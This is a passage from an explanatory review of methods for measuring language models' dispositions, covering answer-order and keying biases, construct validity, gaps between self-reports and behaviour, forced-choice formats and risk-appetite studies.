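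Meyer and colleagues also ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer. This makes results repeatable but can turn a slight preference into an absolute one. Suppose a model chooses option B with a probability of 60% when B is the gamble and 52% when B is the safe option. With ordinary sampling, it would take the gamble 60% of the time when the gamble is B and 48% when it is A, an average of 54%. This shows slight preferences for risk and for B. At temperature zero, it would choose B every time, and the formulas would give it no preference for risk and the largest possible bias toward B.

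Temperature zero can exaggerate a trait in the same way. A model with a 52% probability of taking each gamble would take every one, so it is unclear how sampling would have changed the overall result. In some of the checks on open-weight models, the researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers directly instead of having the model write one. Across all ten combinations of settings they tried, the correlation between reverse-keying and apparent consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. This suggests that temperature zero did not create the pattern, although they did not run these checks on the proprietary models.

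### Balanced keying

An evaluator can prevent much of the problem by using equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items and reporting the bias alongside the trait. For example, a test of risk appetite could use "Take the short road that sometimes floods" as one item and "Take the long road that never floods" as another. True opposites are difficult to write, and reverse-keyed items can be slightly less valid even for people. They also often contain negations, which models handle unreliably, but leaving out the negated items barely changed Meyer and colleagues' personality results.

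An easier method might be to keep the statements and reverse the scale on half of the items, so that 5 sometimes means "disagree". Meyer and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Reversing the scale on every item did not solve the problem.

The scoring has to account for which items are reverse-keyed. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) revised their earlier comparison of language models with Lithuanian employees, in which 13 of the 68 items were reverse-keyed. The new scoring reverses the models' answers to those items before comparing them with the reversed human answers. The revisions changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion.

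### Swapped option order

When a task offers two options, presenting each item in both orders serves the same purpose as balanced keying. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the models it tested strongly preferred the option labelled "A", and averaged their answers over all possible orders to remove this preference. This corrects the average but can hide how little a model responded to the question.

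*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas that no rule could settle. In one, between fairness and total benefit, Claude Opus 4.8 chose whichever option was labelled B, in all 20 runs with the options in one order and all 20 with the order swapped. Averaged over both orders, it chose each side exactly 50% of the time, as if it valued them equally.

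Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of items on which a model mostly gives the same letter in both orders. An indifferent model that picks letters at random will also do this on some items. With 20 runs per order, it has a 41% chance of a majority for A, a 41% chance of a majority for B and an 18% chance of a tie. The probability of the same majority in both orders is therefore 2 × 0.412², or 34%, which is about six items out of 18 on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly gave the same letter in both orders on all 18 items and Opus 4.8 on 11, both more than chance would explain, while GPT-5.5 did so on none.

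The bias also varied with the software used to reach the model, the reasoning setting and the language. Opus 4.8 gave the same letter on 11 items through Anthropic's command-line program, seven through the company's programming interface, and four through that interface with reasoning turned on. The later Claude Opus 5 did so on at most one item in English but on three in Korean. Evaluators should therefore report all three conditions along with the score, and check for the bias again if any of them changes.

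### Varied labels

Swapping the contents of options A and B changes both the letter and the position of the gamble, so it can't show which of the two the model prefers. Researchers disagree about which matters more, according to the review in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. It also reports that telling a model the order is random does not eliminate the bias. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can sometimes list option B first. These imaginary results show how often a model takes the gamble in each layout:

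| | Gamble listed first | Gamble listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble labelled A | 40% | 45% |
| Gamble labelled B | 60% | 65% |

The model takes the gamble 52.5% of the time on average. Labelling it B instead of A adds 20 percentage points, and listing it second instead of first adds 5. An evaluator who used only the two usual layouts, with A first, would see the model take the gamble 40% of the time when it is A and 65% when it is B. The average would still be 52.5%, but the evaluator could not tell that most of the 25-point gap came from the letter.

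Labels that have their own meaning, such as "yes" and "no", are harder to balance. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts in several ways, such as "Is this sentence a definition?" and "Do you disagree that this sentence is a definition?" Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. But on the English questions, GPT-4o agreed with the statement in 63% of cases when offered two neutral options, 37% when agreeing meant answering "yes", and 43% when agreeing meant answering "no". A preference for "no" should have raised the last figure above 63%. It seems more likely that the model rejected statements more often when asked to agree or disagree with them, or misread the question.

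An evaluator can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking the model to choose between two described actions instead of answering yes or no. If the labels have to be words, the evaluator should try several pairs. In the sentiment test described earlier, swapping the order of "comedy" and "tragedy" would not have shown that the models' ranking changes with other labels.

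## Construct validity: does the score measure what it names?

Suppose a model takes the riskier option on 70% of the items in a test of risk appetite. It passes the control items, and its answers don't change with the order or labels of the options. The 70% could still reflect something other than risk appetite, such as a preference for acting over waiting. Psychologists disagree about what evidence would show which trait the score reflects, and their theories lead to different experiments.

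### Three theories of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations with what researchers can observe. An evaluator might predict that models with high scores for risk appetite will recommend stocks and career changes more often than models with low scores, but will do no better on tests of finance. Each correct prediction supports the claim that the score measures risk appetite. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because either the test or the evaluator's theory of how risk appetite affects behavior may be wrong.

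In 1989 Samuel Messick treated validity as a single argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes five of them. Applied to the risk score, they raise these questions:

| Kind of evidence | Question about the risk score |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover health, careers and money, or only gambles? |
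| Response processes | Does the model weigh the possible loss, or only calculate the expected value? |
| Internal structure | Do models that take risks on some items also take them on others? |
| Relations to other variables | Does the score predict how risky the model's advice is? |
| Consequences | What happens to clients if a bank uses the score to choose a model? |

On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test. The 70% might be enough evidence that the model will take risks on similar items, but not that it is too reckless to advise pensioners. An interpretation that is valid for people needs new evidence before it is applied to a language model.

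In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. By this standard, the 70% score measures risk appetite only if the model has a risk appetite and raising it would raise the score. Correlations can be evidence of this causal link, but they can't substitute for it.

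The theories can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A risk score might correctly predict a model's advice about stocks, careers and travel even though the model learned a separate habit for each topic. Every prediction in Cronbach and Meehl's network would hold, but the test would fail Borsboom's standard because no single attribute causes the answers. The difference would matter if the developer retrained the model to give more cautious financial advice. Its career advice should also become more cautious if the answers share a cause, but might not change if the habits are separate. An evaluator could run this experiment, but telling the model to pick the risky options would not be an adequate substitute for retraining, because that could change the score without changing any underlying tendency.

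Borsboom's first condition is harder to meet for some constructs than for others. Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, so a model's agreement with "I worry about the future" may not refer to anything in the model. Lin recommends defining computational counterparts of human traits that keep their role in explaining behaviour. This is fairly easy for risk appetite, which an evaluator can define as a willingness to accept a wider spread of outcomes in return for a better average. That definition doesn't require the model to feel anything.

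### Mapping behaviour across contexts

Voudouris and colleagues want evaluators to measure how behaviour changes with context instead of averaging it over a fixed set of items. They write the quantity of interest as

p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour *v*, given features of the context π and properties of the system θ. Measuring a propensity takes four steps. The evaluator defines the system, proposes which features of the context affect the behaviour, measures those features independently of the system's answers, and varies them while recording how often the behaviour occurs.

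For risk appetite, one such feature is the size of the prize. Suppose two imaginary models choose many times between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize:

| Prize | $2,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 | $3,500 | $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A takes the gamble | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Model B takes the gamble | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both models take the gamble half the time on average, so an ordinary test would give them the same score. Model A becomes indifferent at a prize of $3,000, where the gamble is worth $1,500 on average, so it requires about $500 in extra expected value to take the risk. Model B's choices don't depend on the prize and may be random. Model A's $500 figure also doesn't depend on other models, whereas a score calculated from a group's answers can shift when another model joins the group.

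Defining the system matters because the same language model can be part of several products. A bank's chatbot may add a system prompt, a content filter and a tool that looks up share prices. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to putting a glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the box and the glass together may not be. Testing either the model or the chatbot therefore doesn't measure the other's risk appetite.

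This approach requires a theory of which features matter, but not knowledge of what happens inside the network. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no mature theory of this kind exists. The evaluator can also give the curve the wrong name. Their own example is a propensity for honesty, but they propose to record whether a system gives disallowed instructions under pressure. A system could refuse dishonestly or comply honestly, so the curve would be a better measure of harmful compliance than of honesty. Model A's curve has a similar but smaller problem, since it might reflect a tendency to choose large numbers.

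### Convergent and discriminant evidence

One way to check whether a score measures the trait it names is to measure that trait by different methods. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), measurements of the same construct should correlate (convergent evidence), and they should correlate more strongly than measurements of different constructs (discriminant evidence). In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table for examining both kinds of evidence.

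Suppose an evaluator scores many models for risk appetite and deference, using a questionnaire and the advice they give. This produces four scores per model and six correlations. The table shows two imaginary outcomes:

| Pair of scores | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite in the questionnaire and in advice | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Deference in the questionnaire and in advice | 0.55 | 0.10 |
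| Risk appetite and deference, both in the questionnaire | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Risk appetite and deference, both in advice | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Risk appetite in the questionnaire, deference in advice | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Deference in the questionnaire, risk appetite in advice | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the first outcome, the highest correlations are between two measurements of the same trait. In the second, they are between different traits measured the same way, which suggests that the scores depend more on the method than on the trait. A response bias affecting every questionnaire item could produce this. If all six correlations were 0.60, the methods would agree but fail to separate the traits, and both might be measuring something more general, such as capability.

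A low correlation can also result from noisy scores. On average, the correlation between two scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the advice score only 0.4, even a perfect relation between the underlying traits would give a correlation of about 0.60. An evaluator should estimate both reliabilities before concluding that two methods measure different things.

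Two question formats in the same questionnaire can fail to converge, even when they are meant to measure the same tendency. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used both direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios to measure tendencies such as refusing harmless requests. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

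*AI Psychometrics* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about four older models. It reports discriminant and predictive validity for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and convergent validity for all except Llama 2. The newer model in each family did better than the older one. But much of this evidence, such as Cronbach's alpha and factor loadings, shows how questionnaire answers relate to one another, not what a model does elsewhere.

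### From human tests to model scores

Researchers who give a human test to a language model often rely on an argument like this:

1. The test measures a certain trait in people.
2. The model answers the test coherently.
3. The model's score therefore measures the same trait in the model.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that the model's answers are coherent for the same kind of reason as people's answers. A man who disagrees with sexist statements may do so because he respects women, and that respect may also affect how he treats them. A model may disagree because its training discouraged agreement with offensive statements, and that training may have no effect on the reference letters it writes.

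Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this inference by giving 17 models a psychometric test and a realistic task for each construct. For sexism, the models answered a 22-item test and wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women. For racism, they answered an eight-item test and recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users in ten American cities. For five moral values, such as fairness and respect for authority, they answered a 30-item test and gave advice on 227 moral dilemmas.

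Reliability was mixed. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as the 144 people who took both versions. Replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark usually left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect on some models. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

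The tests correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. The correlation was 0.47 between sexism and racism, 0.43 between respect for authority and benevolent sexism (the belief that women need men's protection), and −0.37 between fairness and hostile sexism. This seems to support the second premise, but none of the three correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.48 in size with 17 models.

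The scores did not predict behaviour. For the 16 models that could do the realistic tasks, correlations between test scores and behaviour were weakly positive at best. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave with more bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism test, but its reference letters scored highest for gendered language.

This is good evidence that a low score should not reassure us, but weaker evidence about what the tests measure, because the behavioural measures have problems too. The letter measure compares how often five groups of words appear in letters for men and women. One group, meant to capture warm and social language, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". "I recommend her for her talent" contains two words from this group and "I recommend him for his talent" contains one, so the measure would count two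 letters as biased even if they differed only in their pronouns.

The housing task partly depends on capability, because a model can steer white users towards richer areas only if it knows which areas are richer. Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, showed almost no difference between white and Black users, while Qwen 2.5 72B showed the largest. Larger models may also be better at recognising that they should reject a racist statement. Size could then lower the test score and raise the behavioural score, producing a negative correlation between them even if prejudice affected neither.

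### What models say about themselves and what they choose

The study of prejudice used questions on which models have an obvious reason to give acceptable answers. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) looked at a wider range of traits. It gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and work towards goals, followed by tasks that psychologists use with people. In the risk-taking task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, given that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. Other tasks measured stereotyping, sycophancy and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

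Among people, some personality traits predict behaviour on such tasks. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks, and people with high self-regulation tend to take fewer. Only about 24% of the relations between the models' traits and their behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of these went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of all relations went in the human direction.

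The 52% doesn't show that the questionnaires contain no information, because a relation in the opposite direction from the human one could still help predict a model's behaviour. The percentages for individual models are also hard to interpret, because Han and colleagues calculated them from repeated runs of the same model with different prompts and temperatures. If a model always described itself as cautious and always turned over few cards, its description would be accurate, but this method would find no relation because neither score varies between runs. Differences between models are more relevant to whether a questionnaire can identify the cautious ones.

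In a separate experiment, the researchers instructed models to be self-controlled. The models then rated themselves higher on self-regulation but did not reliably take fewer risks in the card task. This experiment comes closer to Borsboom's causal test than a correlation does. If the instruction had increased self-control, it should also have reduced risk-taking in the card task.

Questionnaires written for humans may ask about the wrong things, so Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as adding disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each item 30 times. Statistical analysis of the answers produced five scales, each with an internal consistency of at least 0.93. The models also responded to 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the five traits the scales are meant to measure.

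The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. For guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, the correlation was −0.14, even though the human ratings were reliable enough (0.62) to allow a correlation of nearly 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models its uncertainty interval included zero.

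Using a language model as the judge might have hidden part of this gap. Models' self-descriptions of responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits, so it needs replication. Still, evaluators who check a questionnaire only against a language model's ratings risk finding agreement that human ratings would not show.

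### STAR and advice on real dilemmas

A broad self-description may fail to predict behaviour because the two concern different situations. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to match the situations closely. Their test, STAR, comes mainly from Google and covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Of 260 statements from human questionnaires, they kept 155 that they could rewrite as advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became advice to do this when upset, which a model can agree with even if it cannot get upset itself.

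A language model turned each statement into 16 situational judgement tests, each with one action that follows the statement and one that goes against it. 2,262 scenarios remained after three people checked each one. Ten more people then chose the better action in each. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters preferred waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

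Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and another model identified which action each answer recommended. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared this advice with the models' ratings of the statements, using only scenarios on which less than 70% of people agreed. This restriction was sensible because a model that generally favours considering other people's perspectives could still advise against it when the other person is clearly causing harm, without its self-description being wrong.

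Every model rated itself below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. The midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to 50% of a particular set of scenarios, so this contrast is limited evidence that self-ratings and advice disagree. Comparing how models rank on each measure is better evidence because it doesn't require matching the two scales. Self-ratings on a trait often failed to predict which models would show more of it in their advice. Some models were even least likely to follow the statements they endorsed most strongly.

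STAR also found that models were far more uniform than people. On scenarios that divided the human raters about evenly, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of its runs on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. People who ask several chatbots about a dilemma like this will probably get the same advice.

### When models can answer "it depends"

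The STAR prompt limited replies to two sentences and told models to recommend exactly one of the two actions. Without this instruction, most models often said that either action could be reasonable. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested how much such restrictions affect the measured gap between what models say they value and what they choose.

Researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time. This gave a ranking of stated values. The models then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other, which gave a second ranking. The researchers measured agreement between the two rankings by their rank correlation.

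The researchers used three versions of the procedure:

| Answers allowed when comparing values | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One of two values | One of two actions | Varied widely between models |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | One of two actions | Much higher for many models |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | Also "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

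For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers about values raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The values and dilemmas stayed the same, so much of the apparent gap came from making the model rank values when it had no clear preference between them.

The drop in the third version has a different explanation. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings, and some models gave almost no other kind. Each value appeared in 150 comparisons. If a model answered "equal" or "depends" in 90% of them, only about 15 would remain to rank the value. The dilemmas lost data in the same way, so the second ranking is also unreliable, and two unreliable rankings can't correlate highly. The near-zero correlations are therefore poor evidence that the models act against their values.

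Leaving out neutral answers can also make very different models look alike. Consider 100 answers from each of two imaginary models:

| | Risky | Safe | Depends | Risky share without neutral answers | Risky share with neutral answers as half votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 12 | 8 | 80 | 60% | 52% |

The first method gives both models a score of 60%, although Model B expressed a preference in only 20 answers. Counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each side, as STAR did for its human raters, moves Model B's score towards 50%. But Model B then scores nearly the same as a model that takes risks 52% of the time and never gives a neutral answer. An evaluator should report the share of neutral answers separately, because a single percentage can't show both which option a model prefers and how often it expresses a preference.

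"Equal" and "depends" also have different meanings. A model that answers "equal" has compared the options and found no difference, whereas one that answers "depends" may have a firm preference once it has more information. If a client asks whether to invest in stocks, "it depends on when you need the money" is good advice. An evaluator could supply the date and ask again. If the model then makes a recommendation, its first answer reflected missing information rather than a lack of preference about risk.

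### Does forcing a choice reveal a disposition or create one?

Taubenfeld and colleagues defend forced choice on the grounds that users often insist on a clear recommendation. In the unrestricted replies they read, a model that avoided committing itself often still leaned towards one action. Mahajan and colleagues' results partly support this view. The preferences that models volunteered predicted their forced choices better than they would have if those choices were arbitrary.

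A forced choice can make a trivial difference look like a strong preference, especially at temperature zero, which Mahajan and colleagues used. STAR avoided this problem by sampling 20 answers at temperature 1, so the high agreement between runs reflects strong tendencies under that prompt. But those tendencies may not reflect the trait, because each model received the same wording in all 20 runs. A model might have favoured the action that the user mentioned last, much as Claude Opus 4.8 kept choosing option B in one dilemma.

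A tendency to give neutral answers can also be a disposition. A model that usually lays out both sides and leaves the decision to the user behaves differently from one that tells the user what to do. A forced-choice test hides this difference, which may affect users more than the small leanings the test still detects. In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, pressure to commit is one feature of the context. A forced-choice score describes how the model behaves when that pressure is high, so evaluators need further evidence before applying the score to ordinary conversations.

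An evaluator can get that evidence by varying the pressure to choose. They could first ask for advice with no restrictions, then ask which option the model would pick if it had to, and finally demand a one-word answer. The order and wording of the options should vary throughout. If the forced choice stays the same across these changes and matches the option that the unrestricted advice favoured, it probably reflects an existing leaning. If it changes when the user mentions the options in a different order, the format created it.

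A model that acts on a user's behalf often has to choose. A model that plans deliveries has to send the van down one road or the other, and a model managing the Iceland booking either pays before the offer expires or lets it lapse. Forced-choice tests are closer to these situations than to ordinary advice. But the evaluator should still include any alternatives the model would really have, such as asking the user first, because a forced choice makes a model that would have asked look less cautious than it is.

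## Risk appetite

Suppose three models plan deliveries, and each avoids a short road that sometimes floods. The short road saves $40 a trip, but one trip in 50 meets a flood that costs $1,000, so the road still saves an average of $20 a trip. The first model overestimates the chance of a flood as one in ten, which would turn the average saving into a $60 loss. The second uses the correct odds but miscalculates the average flood cost as $200 a trip instead of $20. Only the third has a low appetite for risk, because it gets both figures right and still takes the long road, giving up an average of $20 a trip to avoid the risk of losing $1,000.

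An evaluator can tell a mistake from caution by giving the model the odds and the average cost and asking again. If the model switches to the short road, its first choice was a mistake, but if it still chooses the long road, it is cautious. Lottery questions state the odds from the start, so the only possible mistake is in the arithmetic. Someone who asks whether to change careers gives neither figure, so cautious advice may reflect a pessimistic estimate of the odds.

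### Self-reports and behavioural tasks in people

Psychologists measure people's risk appetite by asking about it or by watching people choose between gambles, and the two methods often give different results. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues tested 1,507 people with 39 measures, including self-reports, questions about how often people do risky things, and behavioural tasks. Self-reports agreed fairly well with one another, but the behavioural tasks hardly agreed with the self-reports or with other tasks, a gap that *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* calls substantial.

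Frey and colleagues fitted a model that splits each score into a general factor common to all the measures, a factor specific to an area such as health or traffic, and noise. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, the general factor accounted for 61% of the variation the model explained. Choices between monetary lotteries formed their own specific factor.

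One reason for the disagreement is that many behavioural tasks are unreliable. The general factor had a retest reliability of 0.85 over six months, which *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* describes as higher than that of any behavioural measure. This comparison favours the general factor, because combining many measures averages out their noise. But *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which analysed data on 358 measures of risk preference, also found that behavioural measures were considerably less stable than self-reports.

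### Certainty equivalents

The usual way to score choices between gambles is to find the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum that an agent finds exactly as good as a lottery. Consider a 50% chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing, which has an expected value of $500. The evaluator offers a series of guaranteed sums as alternatives, rising in steps of $10. If an agent prefers the lottery to $340 but prefers $350 to the lottery, its certainty equivalent is about $345. Fish and colleagues convert this into a score by comparing the certainty equivalent (CE) with the expected value (EV):

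(CE − EV)/EV = (345 − 500)/500 = −0.31

A score of zero means that the agent ignores risk. Negative scores indicate caution and positive scores a liking for risk.

In expected utility theory, the utility of the certainty equivalent (CE) equals the expected utility of the lottery. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its winnings. For a 50% chance of $1,000, √CE = 0.5 × √1,000 = 15.8, so the certainty equivalent is $250 and the score is −0.50. For a 1% chance of $10 million, which has an expected value of $100,000, √CE = 0.01 × √10,000,000 = 31.6, so the certainty equivalent is $1,000 and the score is −0.99. The score changes even though the agent's utility function doesn't, so scores are comparable only between agents that face the same lotteries.

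### Predicting advice from surveys and lotteries

Fish and colleagues tested whether surveys and lotteries predict how a model responds to real dilemmas. They began with 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and kept the 29 that passed checks of competence and reliability. Each model took two surveys: DOSPERT, which has 30 questions and covers skydiving and other risky activities, and another with 53 questions. The models then faced lotteries, some with a $10 prize and others with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion.

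For the realistic part of the test, the models wrote advice on 508 dilemmas from study participants and 26 from people's conversations with chatbots. They also rated pairs of ready-made responses to the same dilemmas, one by Grok 4.20, which tends to give bold advice, and one by the more cautious GPT-5.6 Terra.

The 547 human participants completed DOSPERT and the $10 lotteries, with a one in ten chance of having one of their lottery choices paid out. Then 254 of them wrote two dilemmas each and rated responses to their own, while the other 293 wrote advice on four of other people's dilemmas. People with higher DOSPERT scores were slightly more likely to prefer the bolder response, with a correlation of 0.13. Lottery choices did not predict which response people preferred, and neither measure predicted how risky people's written advice was.

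The model scores that Fish and colleagues publish give the following correlations. With 29 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant.

| | Advice written, 508 dilemmas | Advice preferred, 508 dilemmas | Advice written, 26 chatbot queries | Advice preferred, 26 chatbot queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSPERT survey | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| High-stakes lotteries | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

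The study's main result is that, on the participants' dilemmas, the survey predicts both the advice models write and the advice they prefer, while the lotteries predict neither. In humans, too, the survey predicted preferred advice and the lotteries did not, but the survey did not predict written advice.

The result is much weaker for the queries from chatbot logs, which are closest to ordinary use. Noise in the smaller set is unlikely to fully explain this, because the models' riskiness scores for written advice on the two sets correlate at about 0.80. The survey may predict advice on some kinds of dilemma better than on others.

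The effect on written advice is also small. Fish and colleagues labelled one action in each of the 508 dilemmas as riskier and recorded how often each model recommended it. A model that scored one point higher on the seven-point survey recommended the riskier action 5.1 percentage points more often. The most and least adventurous models were 1.28 points apart, which corresponds to a difference of about 6.5 percentage points.

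Fish and colleagues describe DOSPERT's predictive power as amplified in models. The survey explained 28% of the variation in which advice models preferred and under 2% in people. But each person rated responses to only two dilemmas, while each model rated responses to 508, so the human scores contain far more noise, which lowers the share of variation the survey can explain. Slopes are a fairer comparison because noise in the ratings does not shrink them. One extra survey point raised the preference for the bolder response by 0.53 points in models and 0.17 in people. The difference of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.19, so it falls just short of statistical significance.

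### How robust the survey result is

Changing the wording of the prompts did not alter the result. However, the survey predicted the models' written advice better when they reasoned for longer, and did not predict it at the lowest reasoning setting. As a test of whether writing style explained the ratings, five models rewrote a sample of the responses by Grok and GPT in their own words. The ranking of the models' preferences barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.92.

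A model might also give bold advice because the user seems to want it. Fish and colleagues checked this by adding the survey score of each dilemma's writer to the analysis. Each extra point was associated with a 3.2 percentage point increase in the rate of risky recommendations (standard error 2.4). The effect is not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some influence.

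Another possible explanation is that the survey only separates one developer's models from another's. Anthropic's models tend to score higher than OpenAI's on both the survey and the riskiness of their advice, and these two companies made 17 of the 29 models. Comparing each model only with others from the same developer gives a correlation of about 0.34 for written advice, close to the original 0.39, but with so few models this could be due to chance. Five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also roughly followed the trend.

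### Why the lotteries fail

The $10 lotteries can't predict much about how the models differ, because 14 of the 29 models got the same score, −0.017. An agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value would also get this score. It is slightly below zero because such an agent takes a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $10, although the two are worth the same on average.

The high-stakes lotteries separate the models, with average scores from −0.51 to −0.05, but the scores still don't predict advice. In people, noise in behavioural tasks could explain such a failure, but that explanation is weaker here because Fish and colleagues had already excluded models that answered inconsistently.

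Some models favour risk in one test and avoid it in the other. In the survey, Claude Opus 5 rated itself fairly likely to go whitewater rafting at high water, but in the lottery test it recommended a guaranteed $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million. Grok 4.20 favoured both the rafting and the gamble, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected both. Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's survey answers reflect openness to new experiences, while its lottery answers reflect caution about money. However, the pattern was similar when they used only the survey's financial questions, so topic can't fully explain the difference.

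The survey and the lotteries also put the model in different roles. It reports its own preferences in the survey but advises someone else in the lotteries ("Which option should I pick?"). People in the study chose for themselves and could win real money. A sensible adviser who knows nothing about a client's savings may recommend the guaranteed $30,000 even if the adviser would gamble, so comparisons between human and model lottery scores are unreliable. The difference in roles does not explain why the survey predicts advice better than the lotteries do, because the lottery prompt is closer to a request for advice. An evaluator could measure how much the role matters by presenting every lottery both as the model's own choice and as a request for advice.

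### From stated danger to decision

A model that triages patients has to judge the danger itself, and may get it wrong. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this judgement from risk appetite. They asked agents to rate the danger from 0 to 100, then examined what the agents did at each rating.

Six models and 100 people completed three simulated tasks. In one, they flew a drone through hidden winds and chose at each step whether to correct its course or press on. In another, they watched a patient's vital signs change and assigned one of five levels of urgency. In the third, they divided money among assets of low, medium and high volatility after seeing their recent prices.

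Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest. They then fitted a curve for each agent and task:

P(decision ≤ k) = σ(θ_k − βx)

Here *x* is the stated danger on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function. The thresholds θ_k and the slope β describe how an agent's decisions change as its stated danger rises. The curve gives an expected decision E(x) for every level of danger, and the agent's risk attitude is the average of E(x) over that range. For example, an agent that takes the boldest action (5) whenever it rates the danger below 0.6, and the most cautious action (1) otherwise, scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. An agent that makes the same switch at 0.4 scores 2.6.

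Ranking the models from most cautious to boldest gave this result:

| Task | Most cautious | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Boldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
| Triage | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |
| Investment | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |

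Apart from Grok 4, the models keep the same order in all three tasks. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sun and colleagues report a W of 1.00 (p = 0.017), but this excludes Grok 4. For all six models, W is 0.62 (p ≈ 0.10).

Chance is still a poor explanation for the other five models ranking in the same order in all three tasks. If the rankings were random, five given models would do so only once in 14,400 times. Because any one of the six models could have been left out, the probability rises to at most 1 in 2,400. Excluding Grok 4 matters more for anyone who wants to use the test, because an evaluator who saw only the drone flights would have called it the boldest model, when it was the most cautious in triage and investment.

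A reliability check set in advance might have justified excluding Grok 4. When it gave similar danger ratings, it made its most common decision only 80% of the time on average, compared with at least 88% for the other models. But a check on the danger ratings would also have raised doubts about Qwen3 Max, whose ratings of identical drone conditions varied even more than Grok 4's.

### Is stated danger free of risk attitude?

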